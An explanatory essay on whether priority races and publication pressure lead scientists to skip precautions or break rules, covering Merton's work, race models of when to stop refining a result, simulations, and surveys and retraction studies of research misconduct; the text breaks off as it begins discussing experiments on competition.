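# Priority races and publication pressure as causes of risk-taking in science

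## What priority is, and the argument that competing for it makes science riskier

Priority is recognition as the first to make and disclose a discovery. Scientists seldom own their discoveries, so their main reward is credit, which tends to lead to jobs, prizes and grants. Two or more teams are in a priority race when they work on the same result at the same time and the first to publish gets more credit than the rest. Scientists call losing such a race "being scooped."

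Sociologists and economists who write about these races mostly ask who deserves the credit and whether society gets its knowledge sooner. But people have also long worried about haste. In 1828–29 the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon complained that a man of science, haunted by the thought of a competitor, had to hide himself and do "in haste and isolation" work that called for deliberation. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton quoted the complaint in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). The Saint-Simonians were concerned about wasted effort, but the argument examined here is that people who hurry to be first may take chances with their own health and other people's.

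### Why scientists fight over who came first

The modern study of priority starts with Merton's 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. He returned to the subject repeatedly over the next decade, most readably in a 1968 lecture published as *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970). *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir of the race to find the structure of DNA, prompted the lecture. Merton thought scientists had long competed for priority, and that the many reviewers who took the memoir as proof that science had recently become competitive had not looked at the past. Newton left at least twelve versions of a defence of his claim to the calculus against Leibniz. As president of the Royal Society, he also appointed a committee to judge the dispute, packed it with his own supporters, and anonymously wrote the preface to its second published report. Galileo, Descartes, Laplace and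 Faraday also fought for priority.

The obvious explanation is vanity, and Merton rejected it. Men who hardly ever pressed a claim elsewhere in life, such as Henry Cavendish and James Watt, pressed one in science. Friends and onlookers often took up a discoverer's cause with little to gain from it. (This second point is weaker than it looks. In the same lecture Merton describes colleagues and compatriots joining these quarrels out of group loyalty, which is not quite disinterest.)

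Merton blamed the reward system. A scientist's task is to add to knowledge, so only an original contribution counts as having done the task, and only other scientists can certify that a contribution was original. A scientist who loses priority loses that certification as well as the acclaim, so a modest person has nearly as much reason to fight for priority as a vain one. Merton called the emphasis on originality "pathogenic" and traced several bad habits to it: secrecy in the early stages of work, violent disputes, and an unending flow of premature publications meant to stake a claim. None of these is a safety failure, so linking Merton's argument to accidents requires a further step.

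Science also has a norm of humility, which requires scientists to stress how little they have achieved. Merton thought that the two norms conflict within the same person. While gathering the documents that would prove his priority over Alfred Russel Wallace, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell that it was "miserable in me to care at all about priority". Merton also suggested that if a biography says its subject cared nothing for priority, a priority fight probably follows within a few pages. He found one in a biography of the neurologist Charcot, about thirty pages after such a claim. If scientists are ashamed of wanting to be first, asking them whether rivalry makes them cut corners will probably produce too many denials. Even so, eminent American scientists in an earlier survey named rivalry second most often, after curiosity, as a spur to their work.

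### How often rivals are really there

A fear of being scooped is reasonable only if other people are close to the same result. Merton held that they usually are. He called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples", building on a list of some 150 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. In 1961 he claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that appear to have been made by one person (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an online commentary). He reasoned that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, and enough people turn to a problem, somebody will solve it.

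The strong version is hard to test, because any discovery with one known author can count as a multiple that somebody cut short. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) objects that this reasoning begs the question, and recommends studying individual theorems and the people who proved them. Merton himself qualified his bolder claims. He wrote that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely.

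*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) attempts a test on more than 40 million journal articles. Its measure, the disruption index, compares later papers that cite a given paper but not the older work it builds on with those that cite both. If most later papers stop citing the older work, the new paper has displaced it. The study counts several papers that independently displace the same older work as a multiple discovery, and it finds that breakthroughs typically come in such groups. This is a looser standard than Merton's, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same result. Merton had modelled multiples with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate and makes large clusters very rare. The citation data instead show a long tail, with some clusters far bigger than chance would produce. If that is right, many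 rivals work on a small number of problems, and the fear of being scooped should be intense in some fields and nearly absent in others.

Open quarrels have become rarer. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples in detail and counted how many led to strenuous disputes.

| Period | Share of multiples that scientists strenuously contested |
|---|---|
| Before 1700 (36 cases) | 92% |
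| 1700–1799 | 72% |
| 1800–1849 | about the same |
| 1850–1899 | 59% |
| 1900–1949 | 33% |

The early figure is probably too high, because quarrels left letters and pamphlets behind, while peaceful coincidences may have left no record. The decline also doesn't mean that scientists race less. Merton's explanation was that they had become more aware of how many others were at work, and so were slower to suspect theft. That same awareness may well make them hurry more.

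### The case for the priority rule

Economists and philosophers have defended giving credit to whoever comes first. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David set out an influential economic account of the reward system in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). The argument is roughly that nobody can check how hard a scientist is thinking, so an employer who pays for effort may get very little of it. A result is much easier to check, and society needs it only once, since a second discovery of the same fact adds little beyond confirmation. Credit for the first result therefore rewards effort without anyone having to monitor it.

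The rule also encourages scientists to disclose their discoveries. Economists call knowledge a public good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else, and once it is public the discoverer can hardly charge for it. A discoverer might therefore prefer to keep it secret, but a secret discovery earns no priority, so the rule works as "an incentive scheme for disclosure" (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996). Stephan and Levin (1996) likewise credit the interest in priority with going a long way towards solving the public-good problem. David, in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, points out that the growth of knowledge depends on rapid and wide disclosure, because other people can then discard the unreliable findings and combine the sound ones.

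Many seventeenth-century men of science kept their work secret, and Robert Boyle worried constantly about what he called "philosophical robbery". Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, offered to secure the claims of Boyle and others by printing their papers very quickly. Secrecy gave way to publication under an arrangement that relied on speed from the start.

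A different defence of the priority rule concerns who works on what. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, starts from the feature that seems most unfair, that a runner-up gets nothing however close the finish. He explains the rule as a way to spread resources over research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A toy example (not his) shows how laboratories competing for credit can spread themselves across methods. Suppose two methods might solve a problem, one with a 60% chance of working and the other with 30%, and ten equally good laboratories must each choose one. If all ten take the better method, each has a 6% chance of the credit, and any laboratory that moves to the neglected method raises its chance to 30%. If we ignore the chance that both methods work, laboratories will keep moving, without anyone assigning them, until about seven are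 on the first method and three on the second.

Merton added that the losers' work need not be a waste. Several teams working on a hard problem are more likely to solve it than one, and other scientists are less likely to overlook a finding that several people report. He suggested there must be an ideal amount of duplication, enough to make success probable but not so much that the last team adds nothing, and he admitted he could not calculate it.

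This defence could be correct and still leave the safety question open, because it concerns only how soon results arrive and how well scientists spread their effort across projects. A laboratory earns priority for its result whether or not it checked the ventilation first.

### Other kinds of pressure, and what counts as accepting a risk

Scientists hurry for several reasons, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. One reason is a priority race, which requires an actual rival. The mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled learning that Georges Bouligand was working on the same questions in potential theory and realising "that he must hurry". He sent a short note, then found that Bouligand had submitted his own results to the French Academy in a sealed envelope the day before.

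Publication pressure is the felt need to publish often or prominently to keep a post or win grants. Scientists feel it whether or not they have a rival working on the same topic. *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) describes how physicists at every career stage feel pushed to claim significant advances and publish in prominent journals, because committees weigh such papers when they decide on jobs, tenure and funding.

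Competition for grants can make rivals of researchers working on unrelated problems. A cell biologist and a materials chemist, for example, can compete for the same fellowship. This competition also shapes which work a laboratory proposes, before there are any results to publish.

Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a date, whatever sets the date. A group with three days at a shared X-ray source has to finish by the third day even if no other group is interested in its protein. A race can produce schedule pressure, but so can a conference, a funder or a product launch. The difference matters in practice because sharing credit with a runner-up would ease the pressure of a race somewhat but wouldn't help the group at the X-ray source.

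The maturation period is the time a team works on a result before disclosing it. Wallace wrote his paper on natural selection within a week of having the idea, while Darwin had spent twenty years collecting evidence. Risk acceptance means going ahead despite a hazard that one knows of or could have checked. A team that skips a test because it would take a month has accepted a risk, even though it doesn't know the danger. The term excludes hazards that were too poorly understood at the time to check. When Otto Hahn and Bertram Boltwood raced to find the parent element of radium in the early twentieth century, nobody understood well what small doses of radiation do to a body over many years. The race did not make them accept whatever harm they risked as a result, because a slower chemist would have run the same risk.

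### The argument in five premises

The argument that competition for priority makes science riskier needs five premises.

1. Credit for a discovery goes mainly to the first to publish it.
2. So the fear of being scooped makes scientists finish sooner than they otherwise would.
3. Some of the time they save comes out of precautions.
4. Much of the resulting harm is external: it falls on people other than those who decide to take the risk.
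5. Rules and colleagues do not make up the difference.

The conclusion is that competition makes scientists accept more risk than they would without pressure to hurry. This does not mean that most scientists are reckless, or that science would do better without races. An earlier vaccine, for example, may save more people than the haste endangers.

Premise 1 would be false if runners-up did about as well as winners in citations, jobs and later funding. It requires only that the gap be large enough to worry about, not that the winner take everything. Scientists' beliefs about the gap matter as much as its actual size, because a scientist who overestimates it will hurry just the same.

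Evidence that teams with close rivals take as long over their work as teams without any would count against premise 2. This could happen if scientists avoided crowded problems, or if they responded to a rival by becoming more secretive without working faster. Merton's list of bad habits includes both secrecy and premature publication, so his account does not settle which response is more common.

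Premise 3 is the easiest to take for granted. A team can save time by working weekends, hiring, leaving out a replication or writing a worse paper, and none of these necessarily affects anyone's safety. A crystallographer who rushes may publish a poor model of a protein, but the poor model doesn't injure anyone. The premise fails if racing teams cut other work but keep their precautions, or if careful preparation is faster. Supporting it requires evidence that teams spent less time on training, containment, testing or consent because a rival was close.

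Premise 4 would fail if the people who set the pace were also the ones who got hurt, as they sometimes are. In 1753 lightning killed the physicist Georg Richmann, who was investigating atmospheric electricity in St Petersburg. The Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled its general meeting, but Richmann's colleague Mikhail Lomonosov asked to present his own paper on electricity anyway, "lest it lose novelty", and the president arranged a special meeting for him. This hurry came after the death, so it is not evidence that haste killed Richmann. Today the head of a laboratory rarely takes the physical risk that Richmann took. The person at the bench is often a student, and the work can also endanger patients, neighbours and, in the case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, children born from embryos whose genes he had edited. If premise 4 is false, the argument is weaker but does not fail, because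 people do risk their own safety for glory, though they have a strong reason to limit that risk.

Refuting premise 5 would require showing that inspectors, ethics boards and cautious colleagues catch the shortcuts, so that hurried laboratories end up no more dangerous than unhurried ones. The "institutionalized vigilance" Merton described, in which scientists stand ready to pick apart each other's claims, does little to support that case because scientists can only criticize what they see. Secrecy keeps rivals away while the work is going on, and by Merton's own account the etiquette of scientific papers removes nearly everything about how the work happened. A reader can notice that an experiment lacks a control but can't tell from the paper whether anyone tested the fume hood.

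## How the fear of being scooped changes the best moment to stop: a model

A scientist with a nearly finished result has to decide when to stop improving it. Another month might produce a cleaner crystal or a larger sample, but it also gives someone else another month to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) modeled this choice mathematically, using structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, as their example. Their model formalizes premise 2, that the fear of being scooped makes scientists finish sooner. It does not include safety, but can easily be extended to do so.

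### Two scientists who cannot see each other

Two equally able scientists have the same idea and work on it separately. Each first invests time and money in starting the project, which in structural biology mostly means trying to grow a crystal of the protein. Investing more raises her chance of success, but by less with each addition. If she succeeds, she chooses the length of her maturation period, *m*.

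Quality, *Q(m)*, rises with *m*, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a maximum of 1. The project's potential, *P*, is the credit a perfect version would bring. It is high for a protein that matters to drug developers and low for one that interests few people. The finished project is worth *P* times *Q(m)*, and the winner gets a larger share of that value than the loser. The loser still gets something, whereas in many earlier models of such races the loser got nothing.

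Neither scientist knows whether the other got started, or when. Each believes only that her rival's start date is equally likely to fall anywhere within a certain span before or after her own. She therefore never learns whether she is ahead, and the best she can do is pick an *m* and stick to it. She picks the one that maximises

exp(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q(m)* × [π*H* + (1 − π)*L*]

Here *r* is her discount rate, the rate at which credit loses value to her with delay, and exp(−*rm*) is the resulting discount factor. *H* and *L* are the winner's and the loser's shares of the credit. π is her chance of winning, including the chance that the rival never started. Working longer raises *Q(m)* but lowers both exp(−*rm*) and π.

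Without a rival, the expression in square brackets doesn't change with *m*, and she should stop when the growth rate of quality has fallen to *r*. If quality is still growing at 3% a month and she discounts at 2%, she gains by working another month. A possible rival adds a second term to *r*, so she stops earlier, while quality is still growing faster than *r*. Hill and Stein prove in an appendix that this term is larger when the rival is more likely to have entered, when the two probably started close together, and when the winner's share of the credit exceeds the loser's by more. The term is zero if they share the credit equally.

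### Why the most important projects are the most rushed

Hill and Stein derive three propositions.

1. When a rival becomes more likely to enter, the maturation period gets shorter and quality falls.
2. Projects with more potential attract more investment from both scientists, so they are more likely to turn into races.
3. Projects with more potential therefore take less time and end up with lower quality.

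Proposition 3 seems counterintuitive because people usually think "This is important, so we'd better get it right," as Hill told Pavlus (2025) in *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped*.

This is because *P* multiplies everything else in the expression, so doubling it doubles the payoff of every possible *m* and leaves the best *m* unchanged. A scientist with no rivals would spend as long on an obscure protein as on a famous one. Importance leads to haste only by attracting competitors, so an important problem that only one laboratory can work on, say because it owns the only suitable instrument, shouldn't be rushed at all.

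Hill and Stein show by contradiction that important projects stay more crowded than the rest, even though the rush makes them less attractive. If an important project attracted less investment than a minor one, its scientists would face less competition and rush less. The project would then be more rewarding in every respect, so they would want to invest more in it.

### A worked example

An invented example (not Hill and Stein's) illustrates the sizes involved. Let quality be *Q* = 1 − exp(−0.2*m*), with *m* in months, and let the scientist discount at 2% a month. Quality then grows at a proportional rate of 0.2 / (exp(0.2*m*) − 1) a month. If she has no rivals, she stops when this rate falls to 0.02. This happens when exp(0.2*m*) = 11, so she stops at *m* = 12.0 months with a quality of 0.91.

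Now give her a rival who has a 5% chance of finishing in any month, and suppose the loser gets nothing. A constant risk of this kind works exactly like extra discounting, as Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2013), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, showed, so she behaves as if her discount rate were 7%. She stops after about 6.7 months, at a quality of 0.74. (In Hill and Stein's own equation, a rival who has certainly started, at some date within 20 months of hers, produces the same 5%.)

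Scientists who lose real races do much better than this. In a companion study of races in structural biology, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations. But the structural biologists they surveyed expected to lose 59%. Because scientists act on what they expect, the table includes a loser who keeps 41% of the winner's credit as well as one who keeps 80%. Values are in points, where 100 points is the credit for a perfect result obtained immediately and without competition. The last column concerns safety.

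| Situation | Best time to stop | Quality | Value to the scientist | Cost of a one-month precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 12.0 months | 0.91 | 71.5 points | 2.0% (1.4 points) |
| Rival; loser keeps 80% | 10.7 months | 0.88 | 65.3 points | 2.6% (1.7 points) |
| Rival; loser keeps 41% | 8.5 months | 0.82 | 54.9 points | 4.3% (2.4 points) |
| Rival; loser gets nothing | 6.7 months | 0.74 | 46.2 points | 6.8% (3.1 points) |

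If scientists judged the penalty correctly, a rival would shorten maturation by little more than a month in this example. Because they overestimate it, they lose another two months. The scientists surveyed also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the measured rate was 3%. Hill and Stein's model assumes that scientists correctly estimate how likely a rival is to enter, so it may understate how much people hurry in a field where they overestimate the risk of being scooped.

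In another respect, the model may overstate the damage, because it assumes that quality depends on time alone. A real team can also hire a technician or work longer hours. Economists who study tournaments like unequal prizes because such prizes draw out effort. A team that responds to a rival by working harder can keep its quality and its precautions, at least until people get tired.

### What a month of safety costs

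Suppose a precaution takes a month and doesn't improve the result. The team might be waiting for a containment room, or training a new student before letting him use the laser. Readers of the paper won't see any difference, so the team gets no credit for the extra month.

For a scientist working alone, the month reduces the project's value by 2.0%, through discounting alone. In the winner-take-all race the loss is 6.8%, because the rival might finish during the month. The project is also worth less to her in the race, so the loss in points only slightly more than doubles, from 1.4 to 3.1. A second, equally fast rival would raise the percentage loss to 11.3%.

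Whether she takes the precaution depends on how much harm it prevents and who would be harmed. Suppose it spares her an expected harm of 2 points, through injury or a damaged career, and nobody else is in danger. Working alone, she gives up 1.4 points to save 2, so she takes the precaution. In the winner-take-all race she would have to give up 3.1, so she skips it. Competition could therefore lead a sensible person to accept a risk she would otherwise avoid.

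External harm is a separate problem that can arise without a race. Suppose the precaution prevents 20 points of expected harm, of which 19 would fall on students, patients or neighbours and only 1 on the scientist. If she considers only her own interests, she compares that 1 point with the 1.4 she would give up by taking the precaution, and skips it. She would do so even if nobody else were working on the problem, so ending the race would not change her decision. If liability or inspection made her answer for the other 19 points, she would take the precaution even in the winner-take-all race.

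Liability would not, however, make her take the earlier precaution, which is worth 2 points. She already bears all of the harm from skipping it, and she skips it anyway because she wants to win. She would take it only if the race were less intense.

The two faults reinforce each other when the scientist's own stake is moderate. If her share of the 20 points were 2 rather than 1, she would take the precaution when working alone but skip it in the race, exposing other people to 18 points of harm. On these figures, competition changes her decision only for precautions worth between 1.4 and 3.1 points to her. She skips those worth less and takes those worth more, whether or not she is racing. A conscientious scientist counts other people's injuries as partly her own, so she values many precautions enough to take them even in a race.

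Delay can also harm outsiders. Hill and Stein compare their racers with a social planner who wants the knowledge and doesn't care who produces it. The planner would choose the same maturation period as the lone scientist, so on their account the extra hurry caused by a race only does harm. But a discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the person who makes it. If a treatment is worth 71.5 points to its discoverer and twenty times as much to everybody else, everybody else loses about 28 points from a month's delay, more than the 20 points of harm that the precaution prevents. Skipping the precaution could then be right. This justification is weaker when a rival is close. The scientist then loses more from a month's delay, but the public loses less because it will soon get the treatment from somebody.

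### When an accident would lose the race

A fire or a contaminated room can close a laboratory for months. Badly wanting to win can therefore also give a scientist a reason to be careful, depending on whether the precaution takes money or time.

In the example, the lone scientist loses 8.1 points from a six-month shutdown and the winner-take-all racer loses 15.8. The racer should therefore spend almost twice as much to avoid one, provided that she uses precautions that require only money, such as a better alarm or a safety officer.

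The result reverses for a precaution that takes a month, which the racer is more willing to skip than the lone scientist. If skipping it risks an accident that would close the laboratory for a year, the lone scientist skips it when the chance of the accident is below 9.3%, and the racer when it is below 11.9%. If the accident would end the project, the thresholds are 2.0% and 6.8%. Delay harms the racer more, but the precaution is certain to cause a delay, while the accident may not happen. As long as the rival is equally likely to finish in any month, the racer tolerates more risk than the lone scientist whenever the shutdown would last longer than the precaution.

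A rival with a known timetable can change this. The race gives the scientist a reason to take care when she has enough time to take a precaution and still win, but not enough to recover from an accident. Suppose she needs six weeks and the rival will announce in twelve. A four-week precaution leaves her ahead, while an accident might not. But if the rival will announce in seven weeks, taking the precaution means she will certainly lose. If losing means getting nothing, she will accept almost any risk of an accident that would harm only the project.

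The racer's loss also depends on whether the accident stops her rival. If an accident is so serious that a regulator closes every laboratory in the field for six months, she keeps her place and loses 5.2 points, instead of the 15.8 she would lose if only her laboratory closed. The wish to win therefore gives her less reason to prevent an accident that would close every laboratory than one that would close only hers.

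### If rivals can see each other's progress

In Hill and Stein's model, scientists don't know each other's timetables, and the results depend a good deal on this. Bobtcheff and colleagues considered the case where two researchers have the same breakthrough at the same moment and both know it. Each would plan to publish just before the other and expect the other to do the same, so the planned date would get earlier until neither waited at all, and their results, with no time to mature, would be worth nothing. Merton listed secrecy among the bad habits that come from the emphasis on originality, but here it gives each researcher some time to work.

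Seeing rivals' progress could also reduce the pressure to rush. A scientist who knows that her nearest rival is a year behind can spend a month on safety and lose only the 2.0% she would lose if she had no rivals. So openness probably helps when one team is well ahead and does harm when two are level. The danger also depends on what rivals know about each other in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of AI development, where teams choose how much safety to give up.

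### Two other models

Bobtcheff and colleagues built their model before Hill and Stein, who took from it the idea that results need time to mature. In their model, researchers have breakthroughs at random times and in secret, and a researcher who is scooped gets nothing. In their illustration, a researcher who would let an idea mature for almost 14 years if she had no competitor publishes after 11 months if her rival has breakthroughs at an average rate of one a year. The model doesn't let researchers choose how much to invest in entering, so it cannot explain why important projects attract more rivals, but it does show what happens when a field becomes more competitive or when the rivals are unequal.

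If breakthroughs become more frequent as a field develops, researchers spend less time on later ideas than on earlier ones. A tool that helps everyone find ideas faster also shortens the time spent on each idea, because it raises the risk of being scooped, but a tool that makes each month of development more productive lengthens it.

When one researcher has breakthroughs more often than the other, she takes longer over each idea because her slower rival is less of a threat. The slower one hurries, and hurries more if her rival's breakthroughs become even more frequent. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017), the published version of the model, extends this to researchers who differ in how well they develop ideas, and again the more efficient one waits longer. If hurrying does come at the expense of precautions, an inspector who can visit only one laboratory should perhaps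 choose the slower one.

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, reached a similar result without assuming that scientists calculate the best moment to stop. They simulated a population of scientists who collect samples of different sizes. Larger samples make a study more reliable but take longer to collect, which gives competitors more time to publish first. Later generations tend to copy successful scientists. When the simulation rewarded priority, samples shrank over the generations and the research became less reliable. Giving more credit to runners-up weakened the effect, as it does in Hill and Stein's model.

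In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results (findings of no effect) made samples smaller, because a small study easily misses a real effect and the reward did not depend on the study's reliability. A higher cost of starting each study made samples larger, because it penalised scientists who ran many small studies.

A peer reviewer quoted in *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a blog post about the project, called its main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The complaint partly applies to all three models. If more time makes work better and coming first is rewarded, some hurry has to follow. Experiments can test whether people really behave like this. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had undergraduates play a game in which they decided how much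 data to collect before submitting an answer. According to Tiokhin's summary in his dissertation, rewarding novel findings led them to guess on less information and to be less accurate. The students had no careers at stake and could injure nobody, so the result modestly supports premise 2 and does not support premise 3.

The simulation still adds to the argument about safety, because its result does not depend on scientists being afraid. If laboratories that skip precautions publish a little sooner, and so place more of their students in good posts, those students will run their own laboratories the way they learned. The habit could then spread among people who have never worried about a rival and who could truthfully say that competition did not make them cut corners. Extra work before each study, such as a safety review, might have the opposite effect. If the simulation is a guide, such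 work would favour laboratories that do fewer studies and take longer over each.

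## Whether pressure to publish and win grants makes scientists break rules

Many scientists feel pressure to publish and win grants even when they have no particular rival. If this pressure makes people break rules, the argument about risk applies to much more of science than priority races. The evidence suggests a small effect. Scientists who feel more pressure admit to minor lapses somewhat more often, but the link with outright fraud is weak or missing.

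### What scientists say about competition

Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007), in *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists’ Work and Relationships*, analysed six group discussions from 2002 with 51 scientists at major American research universities. Three groups consisted of associate professors and three of postdocs, research fellows and assistant professors. The members of each group came from different departments so that they would talk more freely. The scientists brought up competition without being asked about it, and none described it as good for their work.

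Some of the behaviour they described slows science down. One scientist said that people leave "tiny little details" out of their papers because others constantly steal ideas from small laboratories. Another said that colleagues explaining a method over the telephone would omit a critical step. A third had worked for a mentor who received a rival group's paper to review, saw that it would beat his own laboratory to the result, and delayed it. The speaker and a colleague quietly stalled their own experiments so that the rivals would still get the credit. One group described people who run an instrument and teach others as little as possible about it to stay indispensable, which could put others at risk if the instrument is dangerous.

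They also talked about careless work. One scientist's department chair had told her she needed more papers that year, so she published a result that she had obtained three times in one week and could not repeat the next. Another participant said that people skip a second series of control experiments because it takes three months and delays publication by six or more, and by then a bigger laboratory may have published without it. This scientist was describing the trade-off in Hill and Stein's model some two decades before they published it. The example also shows that publication pressure is hard to separate from the fear of being scooped, since the same person often feels both.

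Discussions like these show that such things happen and what the people involved think caused them, but not how common the behaviour is. They also can't show whether scientists in less competitive places behave better, because no such scientists took part. Many of the stories concerned mentors and rivals who were not there to give their side, and people in a group may try to outdo one another's stories. Anderson and colleagues thought that participants would have mentioned some benefits of competition if asked about it directly.

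Later studies have found the same opinions elsewhere. Most of the 56 participants in interviews and discussions for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* named excessive pressure as a likely cause of integrity problems, though many still held researchers responsible for their own actions. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, nearly 70% of the medical faculty who answered a national survey said their work would be better without publication pressure. Scientists believe pressure does harm, but they could be wrong about why their colleagues misbehave.

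### The Dutch survey

The largest attempt to measure the link between pressure and rule-breaking is the National Survey on Research Integrity in the Netherlands. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, sent 63,778 emails to researchers in every field, and 6,813 people completed the questionnaire. Only eight of the 22 institutions supported the survey and supplied lists of eligible staff. The response rate at those eight was 21.2%, and it could not be calculated for the others. The four in five who did not reply may have been more or less scrupulous than those who did.

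Respondents rated how often in the past three years they had engaged in each of 11 questionable practices, lapses that fall short of fraud, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The survey team counted a rating of 5 or more as frequent, and about half the respondents (51.3%) reported at least one frequent lapse. The most common were leaving valid negative studies unpublished (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%), followed by the two practices on the list closest to safety, which were supervising junior colleagues too little (15.0%) and paying too little attention to equipment, skills or expertise (14.7%).

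People are less willing to admit to fabricating or falsifying data, so the survey asked about these using a randomised response technique, in which chance decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a set answer. No single "yes" then incriminates anyone, but statisticians can still work out the overall share. An estimated 8.3% of respondents had fabricated or falsified something at least once in the three years.

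Respondents also rated the pressures they felt. The table gives the odds ratio for each extra standard deviation of pressure, with its 95% confidence interval. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pressure that respondents reported | Any frequent questionable practice | Fabrication or falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Publication pressure | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) | 1.09 (0.75–1.59) |
| Dependence on funding | 1.01 (0.94–1.08) | 1.06 (0.74–1.54) |
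| Competitiveness of the field | 1.04 (0.98–1.12) | 1.13 (0.79–1.62) |
| Workload | 1.04 (0.98–1.11) | 0.93 (0.67–1.31) |

Only publication pressure is clearly associated with frequent lapses, and the association is modest. For a respondent with an average 51% chance of a frequent lapse, one more standard deviation of pressure would raise the chance to about 56%. The intervals for fabrication and falsification are so wide that pressure could reduce fraud slightly or increase it by half.

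The result for funding is surprising, given how bitterly Anderson's scientists complained about grants. It may partly result from the analysis, which estimated the association for each pressure while holding the others constant. Funding pressure and publication pressure tended to occur together. If competing for grants makes people feel they must publish more, and that feeling makes them cut corners, the effect would appear in the estimate for publication pressure, with almost none left in the estimate for funding.

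It is also uncertain whether pressure causes the lapses. Respondents rated their own pressure and lapses at the same time, and somebody who has cut corners has a reason to remember being under pressure. Comparisons between groups also fit the theory poorly. Scholars in the arts and humanities reported the most publication pressure but were the least likely to report a frequent lapse (42%), though many said that several of the practices did not apply to their work. Postdocs and assistant professors felt more pressure than doctoral candidates and junior researchers, but about the same share of each group reported a frequent lapse (52% and 53%).

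Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria. They warn that people often confuse how many researchers have used a questionable practice with how often researchers use it, and conclude that involvement is widespread but not systematic. The Dutch figure of 51% is easy to misread in this way, because it includes anyone who frequently committed at least one of 11 lapses. Roy and Edwards (2023), in *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, surveyed 244 engineers and computer scientists who held a prestigious American fellowship. Of these, 16.7% admitted to academic cheating and 3.7% to research misconduct, while 31% knew directly of a fellow student who had cheated. More fellows may have reported cheating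 by others because some concealed their own, or because several knew about the same cheat.

### Retracted papers and duplicated images

Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, distrusted evidence of this kind because it records what scientists believe and are willing to say. They instead compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011, usually for misconduct, with the papers published just before and after each one in the same journal. They did the same for 2,226 corrected papers, which they took as a sign of honesty, since scientists seldom have to correct anything. If pressure to publish causes misconduct, the retracted papers should be more likely than their neighbors to come from scientists under high pressure.

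Most of the results did not support the idea that pressure to publish leads to misconduct. Retractions were no more likely, and by some measures less likely, in countries where careers or university budgets depend on publication performance. Scientists who published a lot, and in prominent journals, had fewer retractions and more corrections than others. However, retractions were more likely in countries that pay scientists cash for papers (China, South Korea and Turkey), although this effect was clear only when the analysis used each paper's last author instead of its first. Fanelli and his co-authors suggested that belief in the dangers of pressure might be a "shared myth". A few very productive authors have had many papers retracted, and the publicity about them could make productivity look suspicious.

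Their measures of pressure are crude. A scientist who regularly publishes in prominent journals has less to fear from a hiring committee than one with a thin record, so if pressure does cause misconduct, we might expect productive scientists to have fewer retractions, as they did. Classifying scientists by country treats a tenured American professor and an American postdoc in the last year of a contract as if they were under the same pressure. Researchers early in their careers, who often have the most to lose, did have more retractions, but they are also less experienced and, as Fanelli and colleagues point out, less able to defend themselves against an accusation.

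Retraction counts can also partly reflect how closely readers examine different authors, because a journal retracts a paper only after somebody notices a problem, complains and persuades an editor to act. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) largely avoided this problem by using papers that its own co-authors had screened by eye. Out of 8,138 papers in the journal *PLoS ONE*, the screeners had found 346 that used the same image more than once in a problematic way. In 83 of these, the authors had probably just mislabelled an image. In the other 263, somebody had moved, rotated or altered the image, which looks more deliberate.

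The results were similar. The more suspicious kinds of duplication occurred more often in countries that pay cash for papers, but not in those with other publication incentives, and authors who published more were no more likely to have them. However, the odds of a suspicious duplication were about five times as high for first authors in India as for those in the United States, and differences that large between countries can hide smaller ones between individuals. When the team looked only at a group of richer countries, very productive first authors were more likely to have suspicious duplications, as the pressure theory predicts. The team thought this might be a false positive because they had run so many analyses.

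The studies disagree less than they seem to. The Dutch survey found that pressure was clearly associated with minor lapses but not with fabrication or falsification, and Fanelli and colleagues were mostly looking for fraud. Journals don't retract papers because a scientist left a negative result unpublished or neglected a student. Pressure may well encourage neglect while having little effect on how many people invent data. Neglect matters more for the argument about risk, because a team that skips a precaution has usually just left something out and does not need to lie about it.

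### Experiments on competition

Unlike survey researchers, experimenters can decide at random who competes. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They chose 50 of the 95 proposed designs at random, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. In total, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment.

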